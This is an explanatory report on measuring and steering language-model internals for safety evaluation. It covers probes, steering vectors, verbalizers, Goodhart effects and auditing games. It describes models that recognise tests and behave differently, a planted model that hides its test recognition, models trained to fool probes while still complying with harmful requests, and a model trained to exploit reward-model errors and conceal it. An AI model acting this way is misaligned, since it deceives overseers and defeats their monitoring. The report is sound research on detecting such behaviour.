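# Measuring and steering a language model's internals: what changes in safety evaluation compared with black-box testing

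## Outputs, written reasoning and internals: what each lets an evaluator see

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation, one word or word fragment at a time. Developers run safety evaluations on a new model before they release it, and sometimes invite outside organisations to run their own. An evaluator may want to know whether the model can help someone build a weapon, or whether it will deceive its users when it has something to gain. Evaluators usually test this by giving the model questions and tasks and judging its responses. This is called black-box evaluation because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning where the developer shows it. White-box evaluation also reads or alters the model's internals, which include the activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text), the gradients (how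 a result would change if those numbers changed slightly) and the weights (the fixed values set by training).

Measuring and steering a model's internals may give evaluators evidence that is missing from the text the model writes. It also introduces new errors, because people have to build the tools and decide how far to trust them, and an evaluator who changes a model's activations is no longer testing quite the same model.

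### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each one. That vector then travels through a stack of layers. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, while a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on the vector at one token alone. Neither kind replaces the vector: each reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues set out this picture in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and in symbols it is short:

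x₀ = E t

x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + MLP(x₁), and so on up the stack

scores for the next token = U x(final)

Here t is the token, E the table of starting vectors, and U a matrix that turns the last vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token according to those scores, appends it to the text and starts again. The running vector x is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, so what an early layer writes can remain available to a much later one. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found layers writing features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

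A black-box evaluator sees the tokens a model outputs but not the activation vectors it computes, one per layer for each token. The tools for reading these vectors mostly rely on the working assumption that a concept, such as "this text is in Russian", corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that a vector extending further in that direction carries more of the concept.

### Levels of access

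The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. Between the two it places many degrees of grey-box access, such as access to the probabilities the model assigns to each token. It also adds "outside-the-box" access, which means access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. The table ranks the kinds of access to the model itself that matter most for safety evaluation.

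| Access | What the evaluator can do | What stays hidden or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send prompts and grade the answers | Failures on inputs nobody tried; the reasons for an answer |
| Written reasoning | Read the text the model produces before answering | Any computation the model does not write down |
| Activations | Score or translate the vectors at chosen layers and tokens | Whether the model makes use of what the tool finds |
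| Steering | Add vectors during a run and compare behaviour | Whether a change comes from the concept or from the disturbance |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model on new examples to bring out dormant abilities | Whether the original model would ever have shown them |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus gradients and unrestricted experiments | The training data and the developer's decisions |

Written reasoning counts as black-box evidence because it is text the model outputs. It is often very informative, but it isn't guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes growing concern at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve.

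A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 over the internet without letting them read its activations. Classifications of fine-tuning also differ. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserves the white-box label for evaluators who can also choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. This report counts all fine-tuning as white-box because it alters the model's weights.

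Deeper access creates security risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and anyone who stole the full weights could run the model. One compromise, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, is to let evaluators submit any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

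### Probes and features

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to detect a concept in activations. The simplest version needs only subtraction and an average. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for the difference between a test and ordinary use, following an earlier recipe. They took 16 pairs of prompts. One member of a pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. For each prompt they recorded the residual stream h at the last token of a given layer. They subtracted one vector from the other within each pair, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one:

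v = average of [h(real user) − h(evaluator)]

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The two prompts in a pair differ in little besides the concept, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what is unrelated to it. To score a new prompt, the evaluator multiplies each number in its activation h by the matching number in v̂ and adds the products: s = h · v̂. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. If the real-user prompts averaged (3, 1) and the evaluator prompts (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0) and the direction (1, 0). A new prompt with activation (1.2, 5) would score 1.2, which is closer to the evaluator prompts' average score of 1 than to the real-user prompts' 3. The 5 would not affect the score because the direction's second number is 0.

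In each of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at its best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe puts two random prompts, one from each group, in the right order; guessing gives 0.5. At some layers, the probe did worse than guessing. The two groups in the final test were real user chats and items from an honesty benchmark. These differ in topic and style as well as in purpose, so topic and style may explain part of the score.

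With a probe, the evaluator must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, under pressure to use only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly every f equal to zero

Each direction d is a feature, and its f measures how strongly the feature is present. Nobody specifies in advance which features the network learns. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, which is a matter of judgement. In one Claude model, researchers found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model worked on a sum whose answer was 491. The dictionary can have gaps, and it is easy to mistake a feature missing from the dictionary for a concept missing from the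 model.

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation into a list of the tokens that the activation pushes the model toward producing. It does this by replacing all the later layers with a single averaged linear approximation of their effect. The method is still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a version that fits separate approximations to different clusters of activations, because the plain average introduced a lot of noise.

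### Steering

A probe can establish that information is present in the activations. Whether the model uses it is another matter, and the direct way to find out is to change it. Steering does this by adding a vector during the run:

h becomes h + αv

The vector v is a direction such as the one the probe uses, and α sets the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the concept at the positive end of v, and a negative α weakens it. Because activations vary in size between models and layers, Heidari and colleagues scaled their direction to the average activation length, so that α = 1 meant adding a vector as long as a typical activation. A second model graded, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test. Steering toward the evaluation side raised the average grade by between 0.2 and 1.5 points at the most effective settings, depending on the model.

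Steering can have effects unrelated to the concept it targets. At some combinations of layer and strength, one of the models (Qwen3-32B) returned nothing. Weaker steering may also change behaviour simply by disturbing the computation. Careful experiments therefore include a control vector of similar size with no relevant meaning. If the control changes the answers as much as the real vector does, the concept probably had little to do with the change.

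### Turning activations into sentences

Probe scores and feature lists still need to be interpreted. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain text. But no one knows what a given activation contains, so no one can mark the descriptions right or wrong.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this with two models. Both begin as copies of the model under study, though the second keeps only the lower layers. The first, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in the place where a token would normally go and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only z and has to produce the original vector. The pair's loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

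L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a text that V writes for h

A description counts as good if someone could recover the activation from it alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the procedure as a round trip from activation to text and back.

Unmodified copies fail at this because the verbalizer has never been given a mid-layer activation as an input, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm-up. They cut passages off at random points and have another Claude model summarise each one, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the last activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The two are then trained jointly. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor learns by ordinary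 regression to reproduce the original activation from them. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which gives higher rewards to descriptions that led to a smaller error and so makes them more likely. A penalty helps keep the text readable.

The fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², measures progress, where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The fraction reaches 0.3 to 0.4 in the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished systems, so the words still leave out a good deal of each activation.

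Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test this description, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two vectors to steer the model. The steered model ended its line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled. The success was partial, but it connects the description to the model's behavior.

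The method is known to invent details. In the same example, the verbalizer quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The loss does not directly reward truth, and a false detail on the right subject can still guide the reconstructor toward the right region. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but relevant claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once, so the researchers looked for themes and repeated claims when reading the output.

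The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could add inferences that the activation does not support. An evaluator can easily catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but an invented motive is harder to catch. The verbalizer is also slow. It writes around 500 tokens for every activation, which rules out running it on every token of a long transcript.

Another kind of verbalizer, the activation oracle, answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is in a test. This is more convenient, but the oracle can guess the answer from cues in the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by as much as 10 percent.

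### When a model recognises a test

Measuring and steering a model's internals matters for safety evaluation mainly because behaviour in tests may not reliably predict behaviour in use. The main reason for doubt is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness is verbalized if the model states it, usually in its written reasoning, and unverbalized if only a readout (any score or text derived from activations) shows it. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can pass a black-box evaluation and behave differently with real users. The evaluator can discount the result if the reasoning mentions a test, but otherwise can't tell from the transcript whether the good behaviour is honest.

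Counting how often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor measure of its awareness, especially for comparing models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question prompts the model to consider whether it was being tested, which may not have figured in its original answer.

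Readouts of a model's internals seem to reveal awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put in writing. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations pointed to such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, where the model never mentioned it. In ordinary conversations, the figure was below 1%. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any one of them suggested a test. They call this rule arbitrary, so the contrast between tests and ordinary conversations is more informative than the percentages. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing.

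Other readouts have done worse. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's score with the grade for stated awareness on each prompt. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer of any model, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than the correlation for a random direction. The probe may have been picking up unstated awareness or something else, and we can't tell which from their data.

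To score a method for detecting whether a model recognises tests, an evaluator needs to know which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a planted-flaw model, which is a model trained to have a known hidden fault so that others can score detection methods on it. Theirs puts a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and rarely mentions being evaluated in its reasoning. They tried ten linear probes, 22 Jacobian lens readouts and a set of activation oracles, all built without knowledge of the sign, and none recovered it reliably. The sign is an imperfect label for recognition. With a system prompt that identified the model but did not mention testing, it appeared on 99.7% of items from a multiple-choice exam and on fewer than 20% of prompts in every safety benchmark. The experiment therefore mainly concerns recognition of exam-style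 questions, which ought to have been the easy case. Natural language autoencoders were not tested.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in January 2024, before most of these tools existed, when outside audits of leading models relied almost entirely on queries. They mainly objected that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Auditors therefore choose inputs that seem relevant and miss rare failures, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers. They added that black-box results depend on how the auditor words the questions, and that a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers without fixing the flaw. An auditor limited to queries also cannot separate a model from the filters around it, gets unreliable explanations of its decisions,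 and learns little about how to repair it.

White-box access helps with several of these problems. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares the black-box approach to biology without a microscope. An auditor with access to gradients can compute which change to an input would make a failure more likely, while a black-box tester has to guess. Gradient searches on open models produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability that a model has but doesn't normally show, and training on a small number of harmful examples has undone a model's safety training almost entirely.

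A more ambitious claim is that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that it is safe. Queries can reveal a failure but can never rule one out. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to either group than any number of transcripts without pandering. The reasoning is sound, but it is hard to establish that no classifier could do this. A linear probe that finds nothing may have missed information that is encoded nonlinearly.

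A working algorithm auditor replied within weeks in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), conceding several of the points but denying that they matter. The auditor accepts that black-box tests don't reveal which component failed, but argues that an audit exists to decide whether something is going wrong, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. On this view, flawed reasoning inside a system doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. The auditor is concerned with harm to people, and assesses it using all available historical records of how a system treated them.

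Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue more moderately that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and that some questions need more. Training data or source code alone is not enough to determine how a model will behave, because the same data or code can produce quite different models. An output is definite evidence about the system under audit. Queries are easy to repeat and expose few trade secrets, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture, because it requires no theory of the model's internals. They compare a black-box auditor to someone who crash-tests a car, and an auditor with access to the weights to someone who can also inspect every part.

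Much of this holds up well for a system that scores job applicants, but less well for a language model that can recognise a test. An unreleased model has no history of treatment to examine. Cen and Alur argue that AI suits black-box audits better than human organisations do, because hiring managers can misreport their preferences when they know an auditor is watching, whereas a model's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. But a model that recognises an evaluation can also give answers that don't match its behaviour in practice.

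Readouts can't necessarily replace outputs, since in both cases the researchers had to check the output to find out whether the instrument worked. Editing the rabbit in the verbalizer's text changed the rhyme, which gave them some reason to believe that part of the text. They discovered that the probes had failed because a section sign in the answer contradicted them.

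## How reading or changing internals can change the thing being measured

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, and the model declines. It may have declined because it recognised the scenario as a test, so the evaluator steers it away from that belief and runs the scenario again. If the model now attempts blackmail in some runs, using the new rate to predict what it would do with real users requires assumptions about what the steering did to the model.

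### Behaviour in the test, under steering and in real use

Let Y be the behaviour in question, h an activation and v a steering vector with strength α. The evaluator is dealing with three different probabilities:

behaviour in the test: P(Y | test prompts)

behaviour in the test under steering: P(Y | test prompts, do(h becomes h + αv))

behaviour in real use: P(Y | real prompts)

The "do" notation comes from the mathematics of cause and effect, where it marks a value that someone sets from outside. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a causal diagram whose variables are activations, with earlier activations determining later ones. An intervention overrides one variable, and the change then affects the variables that depend on it. The paper points out that researchers have an unusual advantage here because they know every connection in the model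 and can intervene as often as they like, although the variables have no obvious meaning.

A black-box test estimates the first probability and a steering experiment the second. The third matters most, and nobody can observe it before release.

Reading a model's activations does not intervene on its computation. If an evaluator copies the activations, computes a score and does not act on it, the weights and the probability of every output stay the same. Running a probe this way therefore does not change how often the model attempts blackmail or which model the developer trains next.

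### What steering has to get right

Behaviour under steering can represent behaviour in real use only if three conditions hold. The steering vector must change the model's belief about being tested without changing anything else that affects its behaviour. The altered activations must stay within the range the model normally produces. The model must not react to the intervention itself. The test tasks must also resemble real ones, as they must in black-box testing.

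Isolating one belief is hard, partly because a model can hold several beliefs about its situation. Donnelly and colleagues told their planted-flaw model in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that the scenario was not an evaluation. The section sign that marks a recognised test then almost disappeared on every dataset. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. Their explanation is that a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time. A vector built from "deployment" prompts could therefore leave the model partly believing that it is being tested.

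A steering vector can also affect more than its label suggests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with sparse autoencoder features related to scheming and with others related to sycophancy. Both sets raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. Someone who tested only the scheming features might have inferred a special connection between scheming and evaluation awareness. A direction that works well for a probe may also steer the model poorly. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that probes could detect the concepts it tracked almost perfectly from early in training, at every model size, while the directions they found only weakly influenced behaviour.

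Activations can leave their normal range even when each number in them looks ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and an experimenter combines the first coordinate of (r, 0), at the right-hand edge, with the second coordinate of (0, r), at the top. The result, (r, r), lies √2 × r from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues found shifts away from the natural distribution in all three common techniques they examined. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive, because the model can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

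Steering vectors that work can be very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) shuffled the answers to the worked examples in models' prompts, which hid the task, and then added a vector at one layer to restore it. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts for Qwen, and 26 times as long for Llama. They achieved 54% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at that layer and all later ones for Qwen, and 82% for Llama. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the natural size, the effect fell below 2%. Copying in the correct activation at that one layer also did almost nothing, so the successful vectors had not put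 the model into the state it would normally reach there.

In the same experiment, the choice of control affected the conclusion about the Qwen model. A vector for a different task had an effect above 60%, compared with 54% for the intended vector, which suggests that the intended vector's effect wasn't specific to its task. Comparing it only with a random vector of equal length, which had an effect of 18%, would have suggested the opposite. In the Llama model, none of the comparison vectors had an effect close to that of the intended one. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common either pattern is.

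One partial check for general disruption is to compare disturbances of similar size in different places. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered activations at two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model. The activations moved about equally far from normal at both positions, but the effect on the model's stated confidence was specific to one, which general disruption can't easily explain.

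How far an intervention moves activations from normal doesn't show whether it works through the right mechanism, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the study but could respond when an intervention produced unusual activations. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. In a task where the model continues a sentence about a king or queen with "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance were worse than guessing at identifying those interventions in every model (AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46), because the interventions that depended on the pathways were, if anything, closer to normal.

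Liu and Chen had more success looking further downstream. They forced later neurons back into the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test detected the wrong mechanism well when single neurons had left their usual range (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00), but much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method on one grammar task, although that method deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem may be rare in ordinary practice, but it isn't safe to assume that for a new model.

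The remaining assumption, that the model doesn't react to the intervention, may also be wrong, because models in some experiments have described concepts that researchers injected into their activations. A model could also react in simpler ways.

### Altered text and self-repair

Measuring or altering a model's internals can change its later behaviour, or the meaning of later measurements, through four feedback loops. Altered activations can change the text the model produces and then takes as input, the readout can be fed back to the model, training can reward or penalise the readout, and developers can act on the readout.

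Steering changes the tokens a model writes, and each token becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the run. If a steered model writes in its reasoning that the customer in a test scenario is real, every later step can draw on that sentence, even after the evaluator turns the steering off. The behaviour at the end of a long run therefore reflects both the steering vector and the text the model wrote because of it.

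Shih and colleagues traced the effects of such a change in a task where the correct next step was known. They fine-tuned models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Then they edited the activation behind one written state, leaving the visible text unchanged. If the model was using the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% when they edited unrelated directions. When the model generated the sequence itself, each of the next three states followed from the edit in about 86% of items in the second version, and less consistently in the first. A small edit can therefore change the state a model computes from, and the effect can persist. This is harder to show for a belief such as "this is a test", because no rule specifies what a model holding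 that belief should do next.

Later layers can also partly offset an intervention. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named player played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the score of the most likely answer fell by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. It should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if other layers depended on the replaced output. The drop was smaller because a later attention layer increased its own contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

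When a layer is removed from a language model, later layers can make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. If a layer contributes 10 points to an answer's score and later layers restore 7 after its removal, the score falls by only 3. An experimenter who looked only at the output would underestimate the layer's normal contribution by a factor of more than three. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but it also occurred in a model trained without dropout. Because of self-repair, a steering experiment that has no effect gives a safety evaluator only weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

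Layers also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open-weight model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. This correction began to weaken when they amplified the contribution beyond a factor of two, and they suggest this may be why earlier researchers had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest natural value. They did not test that explanation directly. If it is right, evaluators will have trouble choosing a steering strength, because later layers may cancel a small vector, while a large one takes the model out of its normal range.

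### When the model sees its own readout

An evaluator might put a probe's score into the conversation, or an agent might have access to alerts from its own monitor. The model's next activations then depend on the score or alerts, so the next reading describes a model that has information about the measurement.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and then asked for a new sentence that matched a given label. The activations moved in the requested direction, and moved further when the models were given more examples. The researchers note that the words a model has already written become part of its input and may help it hold the new state. In that case, feedback through the text would add to the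 effect of the labelled examples.

A simpler explanation is that the model worked out from the examples that one label meant morally good behaviour, and wrote a kind sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by making the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from a probe and had to raise it without knowing what it measured. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets. On sentiment, the probe's output rose over the session even when the scores were random. A model can therefore change a probe's output by changing what it writes, which may be enough to mislead a monitor, but this experiment gives little evidence that it can change the output while its text stays the same.

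### Readouts that shape the next model

A developer can train a model by rewarding or penalising it according to what a probe finds in its activations, and each update permanently changes the model's weights. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes using probes as rewards in work on hallucinations, where a model invents facts. One reason to use probes is cost, since grading the answers using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 training steps alone.

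A model trained against a probe can lower the probe's score by behaving better, or by continuing to behave badly in a way the probe doesn't detect. The outcome seems to depend on the training method. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model could completely satisfy a fixed probe and still comply with harmful requests. By contrast, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe used only as a reward kept most of its accuracy.

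Even if no readout enters the training objective, developers can use readouts to choose training data, pick a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) or decide whether to release the model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* lists this as a benefit of detecting misalignment, since researchers can then use the detector to test remedies, or even train against it. Published research may also affect later models, because developers train on large amounts of public text, which could include descriptions of the probes and test scenarios that evaluators still use.

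### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four ways this can happen. Here, the goal might be an honest model and the proxy a good score on a deception probe.

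Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart effects. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the best M is partly selecting for error that happens to raise the score. When G and the error follow bell curves of equal width, a checkpoint whose M is 2 points above average can be expected to have a G only about 1 point above average. Extremal Goodhart effects appear when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. For example, the readings of a probe built on ordinary activations may mean little after training has moved those activations far from their original range.

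In the causal kind, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades, which does nothing for learning. Steering can do the same to a probe. If v̂ is the probe's own direction, with length one, then

(h + αv̂) · v̂ = h · v̂ + α

and the score rises by exactly α whatever the model goes on to do. A higher reading at that layer therefore can't confirm that the steering changed the model's belief. The adversarial kind requires another agent with goals of its own, and would apply to a model that learned what a monitor looks for and avoided it.

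Goodhart's law applies to training on readouts and to developers selecting models by them, because both optimise a proxy. It also applies to a model that has access to its score and an incentive to change it. A single steering run with settings fixed in advance doesn't optimise the proxy, but trying many layers and strengths and reporting the largest effect does.

### Performative prediction

A prediction can also change what it predicts without anyone trying to improve a score. Performative prediction, a mathematical framework from 2020, deals with this wider case. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, describe it as a setting in which the choice of a predictor influences future data, typically through the actions people take on its predictions. Write θ for a detector and D(θ) for the population of models that results from using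 it. The error that matters is then

average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

rather than from the older models on which someone first tested the detector. A detector is performatively stable if retraining it on the population it helped to create would give back the same detector.

Performative prediction directly describes training on readouts and developers' choices, since both change which models the detector judges next. It can also describe a model that sees its own score, if the model's later activations are treated as the future data. It doesn't fit the loop through steered text, which may involve no prediction, and the causal notation is more useful there. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues distinguish between updating a predictor and deploying it. Only deployment shifts the data, just as a new probe affects later models only if someone acts on its results.

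### How a detector loses its value

A hypothetical example shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose that 10% of a developer's candidate models are bad, and that a detector flags 90% of the bad ones (its sensitivity) and 1% of the good ones (its false positive rate). Out of 1,000 models, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 9 of the 900 good ones. The other 901 models pass, including 10 bad ones, so a model that passes has a 10/901, or 1.1%, chance of being bad.

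Now suppose optimisation against the detector cuts its sensitivity to 30% and changes nothing else. The detector flags 30 bad models and misses 70, while 891 good ones pass as before. The probability that a passing model is bad is now 70/961, or 7.3%. The pass rate rises from 90.1% to 96.1%, which would look like progress to the developer, although there are as many bad models as before. Anyone who still relied on the old sensitivity would understate the risk that a passing model is bad by a factor of more than six.

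Whether a misalignment detector loses sensitivity depends partly on how the developer uses it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights is enough to get a misaligned model past it. If the developer trains a model to pass the test, a pass is probably weak evidence, and the chance that the model is aligned stays near 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another training idea, the test's original error rates still apply, and a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

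The second figure follows from Bayes' rule, but only if each attempt is an independent draw. The post concedes that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they fall somewhere between the two cases. It also accepts that validation helps little when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against strictly separating training measures from validation measures, because ordinary training objectives already contain many correlates of alignment. Some proxies are better used in training and others kept for validation, and what a developer keeps out of training determines how well it can measure alignment later.

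In practice, nobody knows the detector's sensitivity without testing it. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different when a test catches 60% of faulty models than when it catches 99%, and proposes estimating sensitivity by planting known faults in models. But if those models never went through the optimisation that weakened the detector, the estimate could still be 90%, even though the detector catches a smaller share of the faulty models that did.

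## Audits of models with a planted flaw, with and without access to internals

Planted flaws also let researchers compare audit methods. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team that doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it. If auditors who can read the model's activations succeed more often than auditors who can only chat with it, that access helped, at least for that flaw. How much it helps has varied between games so far, and much of the variation comes from how researchers planted the flaws.

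### A model that plays to its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025) describes a game that many later studies build on. Their model's hidden objective was to please its reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe two stages of training. The model first learned from text that included synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

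An auditor who notices that the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom of the planted flaw. To succeed, the auditor must discover that the model has learned about errors in reward models and is exploiting them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that took part found the planted objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) attributes their success to inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques available to the teams. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success at this task had until then depended crucially on access to the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the teams would have done with activations alone.

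Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use tools for reading its internals. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new problem.

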